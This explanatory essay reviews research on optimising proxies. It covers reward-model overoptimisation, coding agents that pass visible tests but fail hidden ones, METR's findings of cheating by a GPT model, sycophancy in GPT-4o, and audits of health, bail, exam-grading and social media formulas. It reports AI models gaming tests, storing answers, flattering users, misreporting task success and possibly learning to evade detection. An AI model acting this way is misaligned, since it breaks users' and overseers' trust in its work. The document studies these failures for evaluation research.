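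Chatbot developers want answers that people prefer, but they cannot ask a person about every answer. So they collect comparisons in which someone picks the better of two answers, and train a reward model to predict these picks and score any answer. They then tune the chatbot to raise its score, but this can move it towards kinds of answers that nobody compared.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this tuning can go before it backfires. Their results are dated because they used models of the GPT-3 generation, but researchers still copy their design. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard for a good answer. They took 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the one that this "gold" model scored higher as the better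 of each pair. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons and used them as proxies for the gold model.

The experimenters used two methods to raise the proxy score. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers to a prompt and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is pure selection, like hiring the top scorer from n applicants. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

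To measure how far either method had moved the chatbot from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average, over the new chatbot's answers, of log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

For best-of-n this works out as log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives only about 10. Gao and colleagues wrote their results in terms of d, the square root of KL, and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score R:

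best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is zero for the untuned chatbot. α describes how quickly the gold score rises as the chatbot moves away from its starting point, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. Each method has its own α and β. With best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Past the point where the curve returns to zero, the tuned chatbot is worse than the untuned one, even though its proxy score has kept rising.

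The rise and fall in Neth's worked example also occur here in a real language model. The team settled on the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it at 60,000, where it still held. They note that the reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep climb.

As the proxy's number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly, so the peak came later and was higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 of them the reward models were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger chatbot did not exploit the proxy any faster. The 6-billion-parameter chatbot started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from tuning, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The experiment included only those two sizes.

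Bell-curve noise alone would only slow the gold score's rise. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length, and tuning then produces answers far longer than any in those comparisons. They also liken this to the theorem on omitted features, because the proxy fails to depend on something that matters.

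The main limit of the experiment is that the gold standard is itself a 6-billion-parameter model. Any human preferences that model failed to learn were missing from the gold standard, so the curves cannot measure the harm of ignoring them. The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture and may have missed some of the same preferences. If so, tuning against real people's preferences could go wrong sooner than the curves suggest.

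Later work has found the same shape in other settings. Some developers skip the separate reward model and tune the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to results from this method, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve has half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting the training objective for answer length, a known distortion, did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

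Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the number of comparisons limits what tuning can achieve. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score was roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reason is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nobody has any information about the rest. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 2M answers is better than average by an amount that grows only with the square root of log M. Allowing the chatbot to move further than the data can support therefore brings no further gain and risks a loss.

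The formula fits the measurements closely, with R² between 97 and 99 per cent. By this formula, when data is the limiting factor, improving the proxy by going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million should raise the gain by only about 9 per cent.

Developers can also replace the proxy during training. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting the same total distance into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh human feedback before each one. If α and β stayed the same, the final score would rise by β × d × log k. They did not run this experiment, and the formula must fail at some point, because otherwise enough rounds would produce an arbitrarily high score. Still, it suggests that fresh judgments help with the part of the problem that β describes but not with the part that comes from ordinary noise.

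### Stopping early and staying close

Neth suggested watching the goal and stopping when it starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop if nobody can watch the goal. They generated small artificial decision problems, such as grids with a hazard along one edge, and gave each one a random true reward. They blended the true reward with another random one to make proxies, then trained a program on each proxy at increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell.

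That is fewer than one might expect from the theorem on omitted features. The number depends on how the team generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

The explanation is geometric. A program's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and these frequencies are the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces. The true reward rises in one direction across this solid and the proxy rises in another. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually the program reaches a face and can only move along it, in a new direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

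The stopping rule follows from this picture. Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks could separate the proxy from the true reward. The program should stop when

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ × (gain per unit of distance when moving straight along the proxy)

If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so the program stops once a step yields less than half of what a step in the ideal direction would. Such a step points more than 60 degrees away from the proxy, so it could be more than 90 degrees away from the true reward, in which case it would lower that reward.

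The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it also lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the kind of problem. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ could fall, and in about four-fifths of the experiments the actual one would not have fallen. The developer also has to know θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with expert judgments of the true reward, so somebody still has to assess the goal on at least a sample of cases. If the developer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The method is therefore most suitable where a fall would be a disaster and a mediocre result would be tolerable.

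Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tried keeping the system close to behaviour that people already know. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of doing the job, such as typical human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward when the system follows the base policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a system optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition is narrower than the usual sense of scoring well by unwanted means, but easier to measure.

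One simulation has a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, commuting time falls as average speed rises. The program that maximised average speed learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

The remedy is to subtract from the proxy a penalty that grows as the system departs from the base policy. Chatbot developers usually penalise differences in individual actions, measured by KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for penalising differences in both the situations the system reaches and the actions it takes there, and for using χ² divergence, which penalises behaviour that is very rare under the base policy much more heavily than KL does. In a simulation of insulin treatment, for example, giving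 slightly less insulin each time is a small change in each action, but it can push a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward in four of their five settings. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
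| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tried |

Every system did far worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with the χ² penalty. In traffic and insulin treatment, training on the penalised proxy achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, but in pandemic policy it achieved only 11 per cent. The pandemic proxy omitted the political cost of decisions. The best pandemic policies may also have been very different from the base policy, and the penalty discourages departures from it, including good ones.

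The developer also has to train an extra network to estimate how far the system has strayed. The results depend on the weight of the penalty too. In theory, it should be σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy and r is the proxy's correlation with the true reward, so a weaker proxy needs a heavier penalty. But nobody can calculate r without some measurements of the true reward, and the table shows each method at its most successful weight, which an ordinary developer would have no sure way to find. The theorem behind the method lets a developer rule out harm in some cases but does not guarantee a gain.

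Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward for the chatbot, as Gao and colleagues had. The last row is marked "not tried" because they did not train on this model, having found that enough optimisation could exploit it as well.

### Coding agents and the tests they can see

A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and corrects programs with little supervision. Agents now write more code than their users can read, so users often rely on automated tests to decide whether a program is finished. The tests serve as a proxy for the goal of a working program. Researchers can hold back some of the tests as a second measure, which is much closer to what users want than a gold reward model is.

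Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 tasks of this kind, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests check combinations of the same features, as the specification requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. For each task they also wrote a reference program that passes all the tests, so no agent faced an impossible demand. They then calculate

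gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, so it took the hidden tests to tell good programs from bad ones. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and hidden pass rates with each of the three search strategies tested. When the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap in any run was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, the largest gap was 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The gap exceeded by the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in task size, but size was only a rough guide, as the R² of that trend was just 0.21. Giving the agents more steps to improve their programs did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

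Zhao and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call the whole gap reward hacking. Some agents did cheat by storing the answers to the visible tests instead of writing a program that worked them out. But an agent can also write features that work separately and fail together simply because the task is too hard for it. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the gap were due to incompetence. The distinction hardly matters to a user who trusts the visible tests, since the program is broken either way. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a more capable model would fix incompetence and might not fix cheating.

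*Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this objection explicitly, stating that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". It counts only confirmed cheating, as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. The experimenters trained models in one narrow environment where cheating was possible, then gave them HumanEval, a standard collection of short programming problems. What the models had learned carried over to these problems, and cheating rose in all of them. The highest rate was 41 per cent, in Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model.

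*ImpossibleBench* (2025) made honest success impossible by changing programming tests so that they conflicted with the written task. Any program that passes must therefore have broken the instructions. GPT-5, the best-performing model tested, cheated on 54.0 per cent of the conflicting tasks drawn from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. Models cheated less on shorter programming exercises, but the experimenters ran the two sets with different tools, so task length may not be the reason. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and rates for current models could be quite different.

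More capable models generally cheated *more* in this experiment, whereas in SpecBench they had smaller gaps. I would not read these as contradictory results.

Stronger models are more likely to find the honest solution that every SpecBench task has. ImpossibleBench tasks have no honest solution, so extra ability can only help a model cheat. Cheating also depends on more than capability, since newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models showed less improvement.

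### Three scores from one set of runs

Cheating also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up (METR, 2026). METR counts an attempt to raise the score as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids.

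| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its normal rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

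METR does not consider any of the numbers robust. Its staff looked at how the model had earned its score, then judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that it did not change any conclusions as a result.

METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But if a later model appears to misbehave much less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. Training that lowers the number of detected incidents can make that number a less reliable measure of good conduct, as with any proxy. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models on how their written reasoning looks, since that reasoning is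 one place where misconduct shows up.

### Judges that apply a rubric

Many tasks have no tests to run. To check whether an agent handled a customer's request properly, a developer may use a second language model to grade the transcript against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This judge may pass a transcript that reads well even though the agent failed the task. For example, the agent may tell the customer that a booking has gone through when the booking system has just returned an error.

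Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They used transcripts from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database, so they knew which runs had succeeded. They compared a generic rubric with one built from known outcomes. To build it, they showed a language model the cases that the current rubric had got wrong, together with the true results, and asked it to write a better rubric. After many rounds, they froze the version that did best on separate examples. Its five criteria included whether the agent had really fulfilled the request and whether its tools had worked without errors.

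On τ-bench, the judge passed 9 of 52 failed runs with the generic rubric (17 per cent) and 6 with the new one (12 per cent). This is a reduction of a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half as many. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, the new rubric made almost no difference, with the judge passing 22 of 47 failed runs instead of 23. Adding four graded examples to the generic rubric made the judge much worse on τ-bench, where it passed 17 of the 52 failed runs.

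The two rubrics disagreed on three τ-bench transcripts. The new rubric was right about all three, but if the rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. The overall difference in accuracy, 77 per cent against 73 per cent, was not statistically significant, and both figures are below the 84 per cent a judge would have scored by marking every run as a failure.

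The false-pass rate also understates how unreliable the judge would be in use. Only 10 of the 62 test runs had succeeded, and the judge passed just two of them with either rubric. A company that kept only the runs that passed would therefore keep mostly failures, 9 of 11 with the generic rubric and 6 of 8 with the new one. Quinn and colleagues used a single 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and judge, and a stronger judge might do much better. But they did not train the agent to earn passes from the judge. If a developer did, the agent could learn which sort of transcript passes, and the false-pass rate might well rise.

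A rubric built to match known outcomes also leaves out what those outcomes don't measure. The program that scores τ-bench checks the database, so a rude agent passes if it changes the right record. A rubric built to agree with that program need not include courtesy.

### Simpler metrics and narrower models

In October 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computer systems, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* that the trouble comes from training ever more capable models to score well on narrow measures, such as user approval, task completion rates and benchmark results. Companies train one large model on many tasks in turn, and each round adjusts the whole model. Acemoglu suspects that the model overfits to each measure and that this distorts its behaviour elsewhere, producing cheating, overconfidence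 and flattery, though he says the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. He wants companies to simplify the metrics, so that they are harder to game, and to build applications for particular fields, with metrics designed for each.

The experiments give little support for simplifying metrics. A simpler metric usually depends on fewer features, so it omits more of the goal. A program that maximised average speed, which is about as simple as a metric can be, left drivers stranded on the entry ramps. In the insulin simulation, the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin, and patients' health suffered badly. Gao and colleagues got better results from larger reward models, and in SpecBench it was the more demanding tests that exposed broken programs.

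Acemoglu's position has some merit. A metric can fail because it omits something or because it contains errors, and simplicity helps with errors. A reward model with billions of parameters will give some terrible answers high scores for reasons nobody can trace, whereas calculating average speed takes only a sum and a division. People can also list what a simple metric omits, but somebody then has to act on the list, and the obvious way to do that is to add the missing things, making the metric more complicated again.

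Acemoglu's case for narrower models is stronger. The carry-over in *Countdown-Code* is the kind of spread that worries him, and keeping a model to one field would limit where such behavior could do damage. It would not prevent the behavior, since the traffic and insulin programs each had only one task and still exploited their proxies. Acemoglu claims that a model used only for legal work should not cause broader problems by optimizing its legal metrics. That may be true, but it would not help a client whose contract satisfied the metric and failed in court.

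None of these experiments is a direct test, which would train one copy of a model on the metrics of a single field and another copy on those of many fields, then compare how often each cheats in the field they share. In Countdown-Code, cheating carried over from one kind of programming to another, so it is still unclear whether training on code makes a model more likely to cheat at legal work.

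## Audits and field studies of deployed systems

In the laboratory, researchers could check the proxy against a second measure of the goal. Auditors of a deployed system can rarely do this, because the company that sells it usually keeps the formula and the training data secret. They can work from outside, for example by submitting invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. This can show that two groups get different results, but it seldom shows why. The most informative audits are the few in which researchers obtained the inputs, the scores and a record of what happened afterwards.

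### Targets that recorded something else

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a widely used tool and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

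A large academic hospital that used the software provided the insurance claims behind each score, the score itself, the target variable and the patients' later medical records. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

The goal was to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Because it is hard to estimate how much a programme will help a particular person, health systems assume that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. The software then estimated need by predicting each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The system automatically put forward for enrolment anyone whose score was in the top 3 per cent. It referred patients below that but above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

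At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients.

The formula did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. The formula omitted illness that had not led to spending,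 and a more accurate prediction of cost would have omitted it too.

The audit's best-known figure comes from a simulation, which found that removing the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers repeatedly replaced the White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient from just below it, until the next two patients were equally ill. The swaps relied on race and on illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict, so nobody could have made them in advance.

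Changing the outcome that a formula predicts had a smaller effect. The researchers trained three new formulas on the same patients, varying only that outcome, and then examined the top 3 per cent of scores from each.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Proportion of group who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
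| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group, though the new group accounted for less of the spending. Even an insurer that mainly wants to save money has reason to target avoidable costs rather than total cost. The evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite suggests that these programmes do not lower costs overall, and they work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital.

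The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84 per cent. In 2019 they were still planning to put a new target into use, so the 84 per cent reduction comes from a trial on existing records.

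An organisation may be able to compare targets using relatively few records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that AEquity, a tool for finding biased outcome data, identified the least biased of the same three targets in a test on 1,024 patients' records. Someone still has to propose the candidate targets and have records of them.

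COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial and how much bail to set. The courts want to know whether the defendant would commit a crime or fail to come back for trial. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can observe crime directly, so developers use arrests or crime reports instead. COMPAS predicts whether police will arrest the defendant again within two years or whether the defendant will miss a court date. If police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, even a score that predicts arrests perfectly will exaggerate the risk that Black defendants pose.

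Suppose courts release 1,000 defendants from each of two districts. In the north, 200 of them commit another crime and police catch 80. In the south, which has fewer patrols, 240 commit another crime and police catch 48. A formula trained on arrests will rate northerners as about two-thirds riskier than southerners, although they are a sixth less likely to reoffend.

Removing the district from the formula would make it worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crimes. This contradicts the usual advice to include every feature that improves the prediction. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies how the choice of features affects scores that predict a biased target, and re-examines the health programme as one of its cases.

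Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the gap between cost and need because hospital records contained a separate count of illnesses. There is no similar list of the crimes that police never solved, so an auditor who compares risk scores with later arrests is checking the scores against the measure in doubt.

### One aim in place of several

The British government announced on 18 March 2020 that it was cancelling that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. Students in England were to receive the grades they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) by Ofqual, England's exams regulator. Most university applicants in England take A levels at 18.

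Schools proposed a grade for each pupil in each subject and ranked the pupils from best to worst. Ofqual expected the proposed grades to be too generous overall, so it standardised them to keep national results close to those of earlier years. It chose a method that Ofqual called the direct centre-level performance approach, a "centre" being a school or college. In all but small classes, it worked roughly as follows:

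1. Start with the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. Adjust that spread of grades if this year's class had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous classes had.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order of the school's ranking.

If a school's chemistry pupils have usually got 10 per cent As, 30 per cent Bs, 40 per cent Cs and 20 per cent Ds, and this year's class of 20 is no stronger on paper than earlier ones, the top two pupils get As, the next six Bs, the next eight Cs and the last four Ds. The first pupil gets an A even if she is the best chemist the school has ever taught and would have got an A*. The eighth pupil gets a B and the ninth a C, even if their teacher sees hardly any difference in their ability.

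A pupil's own work in chemistry affected the grade only through the ranking. The model did not use the teacher's proposed grade or the size of the gap between one pupil and the next, and it did not allow for a school having recently hired a much better chemistry teacher. Before the results, a critic whose text appears among emails published by Schools Week (2021) warned that students would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". The critic also objected that the method would hurt improving schools.

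Stable national results are a reasonable aim, since universities and employers compare applicants from different years. But Ofqual could have met that aim exactly by distributing the same set of grades differently among pupils. Stable national results were therefore poor evidence that any particular pupil had the right grade.

Ofqual published its account of the model on 13 August 2020 and abandoned the calculated grades within days, after public protests. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each student instead received the higher of the calculated grade and the grade the school had proposed. This did change the criteria, but it dealt with the conflict by largely giving up on stable results, since no student's calculated grade could be lowered and grades overall were bound to be higher than the model had allowed.

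*An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that average grades rose most at schools with weaker past results and among students with weaker earlier grades. Ofqual's explanation is that students near the top of the scale had little room to rise, so equally generous teachers would produce larger rises at weaker schools. Critics of the model could instead take the pattern as a sign that the schools' past results had concealed able pupils. Because the exams never took place, nobody can find out how many grades either the model or the teachers got wrong.

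### Proxies under continuous optimisation

Unlike Ofqual, which issued its calculated grades once, a social media company applies its ranking formula whenever someone opens the app, and people who post can learn what the formula rewards. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger for two minutes. Engagement is a doubtful proxy for what people want to see, because they also stop to look at things that annoy them.

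Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement formula with the latest tweets from accounts that users followed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the formula would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

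The engagement formula selected tweets that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. The tweets it selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers with a worse opinion of that side.

Users still liked the engagement list slightly better overall than a chronological list of the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues' conclusion that the formula does not cater to users' stated preferences therefore fits political tweets better than the timeline as a whole.

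The researchers also tried changing the criterion. They reranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated by whether that person wanted to see them. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than those selected for engagement, mostly because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they wanted took account of something that engagement omitted, but it may also have made their reading more one-sided.

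When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side than under the other two rankings. Breaking ties this way required a further decision about what should count. The result also comes only from a simulation with 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement formula, whereas a platform could choose from far more. Platforms seldom know users' stated preferences, because they mostly observe what people do.

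The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also captured a single moment, so it cannot show whether stronger optimisation for engagement would make users less satisfied. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, stronger optimisation eventually lowered the gold scores. The study also does not show that angry tweets have a lasting effect on readers. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

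OpenAI had a similar problem when it tuned a chatbot partly on users' approval. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to ChatGPT made it more sycophantic. The company trains its models on several reward signals and chooses the weight of each. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's written guidelines already discouraged sycophancy,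 but none of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured it.

The results of those tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because both depended heavily on whether people liked an answer at the time. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

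OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, added instructions to curb the flattery on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to revise its criteria for releasing models by letting problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if the user figures looked good, giving more weight to testers' impressions, and testing specifically for sycophancy.

The testers had noticed something that the scores did not capture, which is some evidence that human evaluators can react to a feature that is not on their list. But OpenAI does not report how often testers have misgivings about an update that turns out to be fine, so outsiders cannot know how much weight a vague misgiving deserves. They also cannot tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the company made several changes at once and did not publish measurements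 of the sycophancy.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these failures have a common source. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a future event in someone's life and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. This definition covers COMPAS, but not an essay grader trained on teachers' past marks or software that applies existing welfare rules.

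Wang and colleagues went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight that had serious consequences and were still in use. The eight include a hiring platform, a lender's credit model, COMPAS and Optum's ImpactPro, which they identify as the system that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. They then tested each against seven objections. One is that targets are badly chosen, and the other six are less obvious from the cases so far.

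An accurate prediction may not show what to do. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring will not help if the student is leaving to move to another city. The decision can also change the outcome, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

Developers often train a system on data from people unlike those it will assess. They built the Public Safety Assessment, another American risk score, from 1.5 million cases in 300 places. Some places that adopted it had a violent reoffending rate less than a tenth of the rate in those cases, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

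Many events in people's lives are hard to predict, even in medicine. The software company Epic claimed an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. This figure is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Hundreds of American hospitals had the tool by 2021, when an independent study found an accuracy of 0.63.

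The fairness objection is partly mathematical. If two groups reoffend at different rates and a given score means the same risk in both, then any imperfect score will wrongly flag a larger share of the people who would not reoffend in one group than in the other. Developers have to give up either equal error rates or scores that mean the same thing for both groups, and Wang and colleagues complain that they rarely explain their choice.

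People also need a way to challenge mistakes, and providing one takes up much of the time that automation was meant to save. In the Netherlands, authorities using a predictive system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and the government eventually resigned.

The last objection is based on Goodhart's law. One proposal for allocating donated kidneys would have favoured patients who were likely to live longest after a transplant. Patients would have had a better chance of getting a kidney when they were younger, so people with failing kidneys would have had less reason to look after them and delay the need for a transplant. This was one reason the proposal failed.

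Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify a system before anyone uses it. In the abstract of the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) put the thesis slightly differently, arguing that predictive optimization fails on its own terms.

*Against Predictive Optimization* reports at least partial evidence for each of its seven objections in all eight systems it examines. But "partial" can mean evidence from a closely related system or the paper's own analysis, and all seven entries for the life-insurance tool Velogica are partial in this way. The paper attributes this mostly to companies' secrecy. Secrecy is a good reason to make developers publish more, but it doesn't show that Velogica has all seven faults. The paper also selected systems for the seriousness of their decisions, so its sample is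 weak evidence about low-stakes uses, and it accepts that showing someone a holiday advert needs much less justification than jailing them.

### The process that the system replaced

One reply is that a fair evaluation compares the system with whatever the organisation would use instead. Judges cannot see undetected crimes either, and a rejected applicant may find it just as hard to challenge an interviewer's impression. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased. They also discuss Johnson and Zhang, who argue that predictive systems improve on ordinary bureaucratic rules because officials tend to choose criteria by intuition, reduce them to crude categories such as an income limit, and never test whether the resulting policy works.

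Wang and colleagues answer that rules need not be so crude, because well-designed formulas that a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. That is an argument against complicated models more than against fixed criteria. They also judge systems by the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise, but a system can fall short of those claims and still be better than what came before. They accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would do other serious harm.

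One of their alternatives is a partial lottery, which picks at random from everyone who meets a minimum standard. If patience correlates negatively with the employer's score, a lottery among all applicants would at least yield staff of average patience. Requiring a minimum score would lower their average patience somewhat. The lottery also discards whatever the score correctly predicts, so it makes most sense where the score predicts little.

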